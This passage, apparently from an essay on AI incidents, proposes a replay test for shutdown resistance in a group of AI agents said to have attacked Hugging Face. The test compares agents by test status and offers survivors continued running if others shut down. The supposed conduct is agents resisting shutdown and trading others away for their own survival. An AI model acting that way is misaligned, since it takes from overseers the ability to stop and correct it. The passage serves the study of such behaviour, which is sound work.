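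Replays could also test for shutdown resistance in a group like the one that attacked Hugging Face. Investigators could recreate the message board in a sealed environment, announce that every run would end in an hour, and compare agents that had passed their tests with agents that hadn't. If only the agents that hadn't passed tried to stop the shutdown, they were probably protecting their chance of passing. If agents that had passed joined in, investigators could offer to let them keep running if the rest of the group shut down. Agents that cared only about their own survival should accept.
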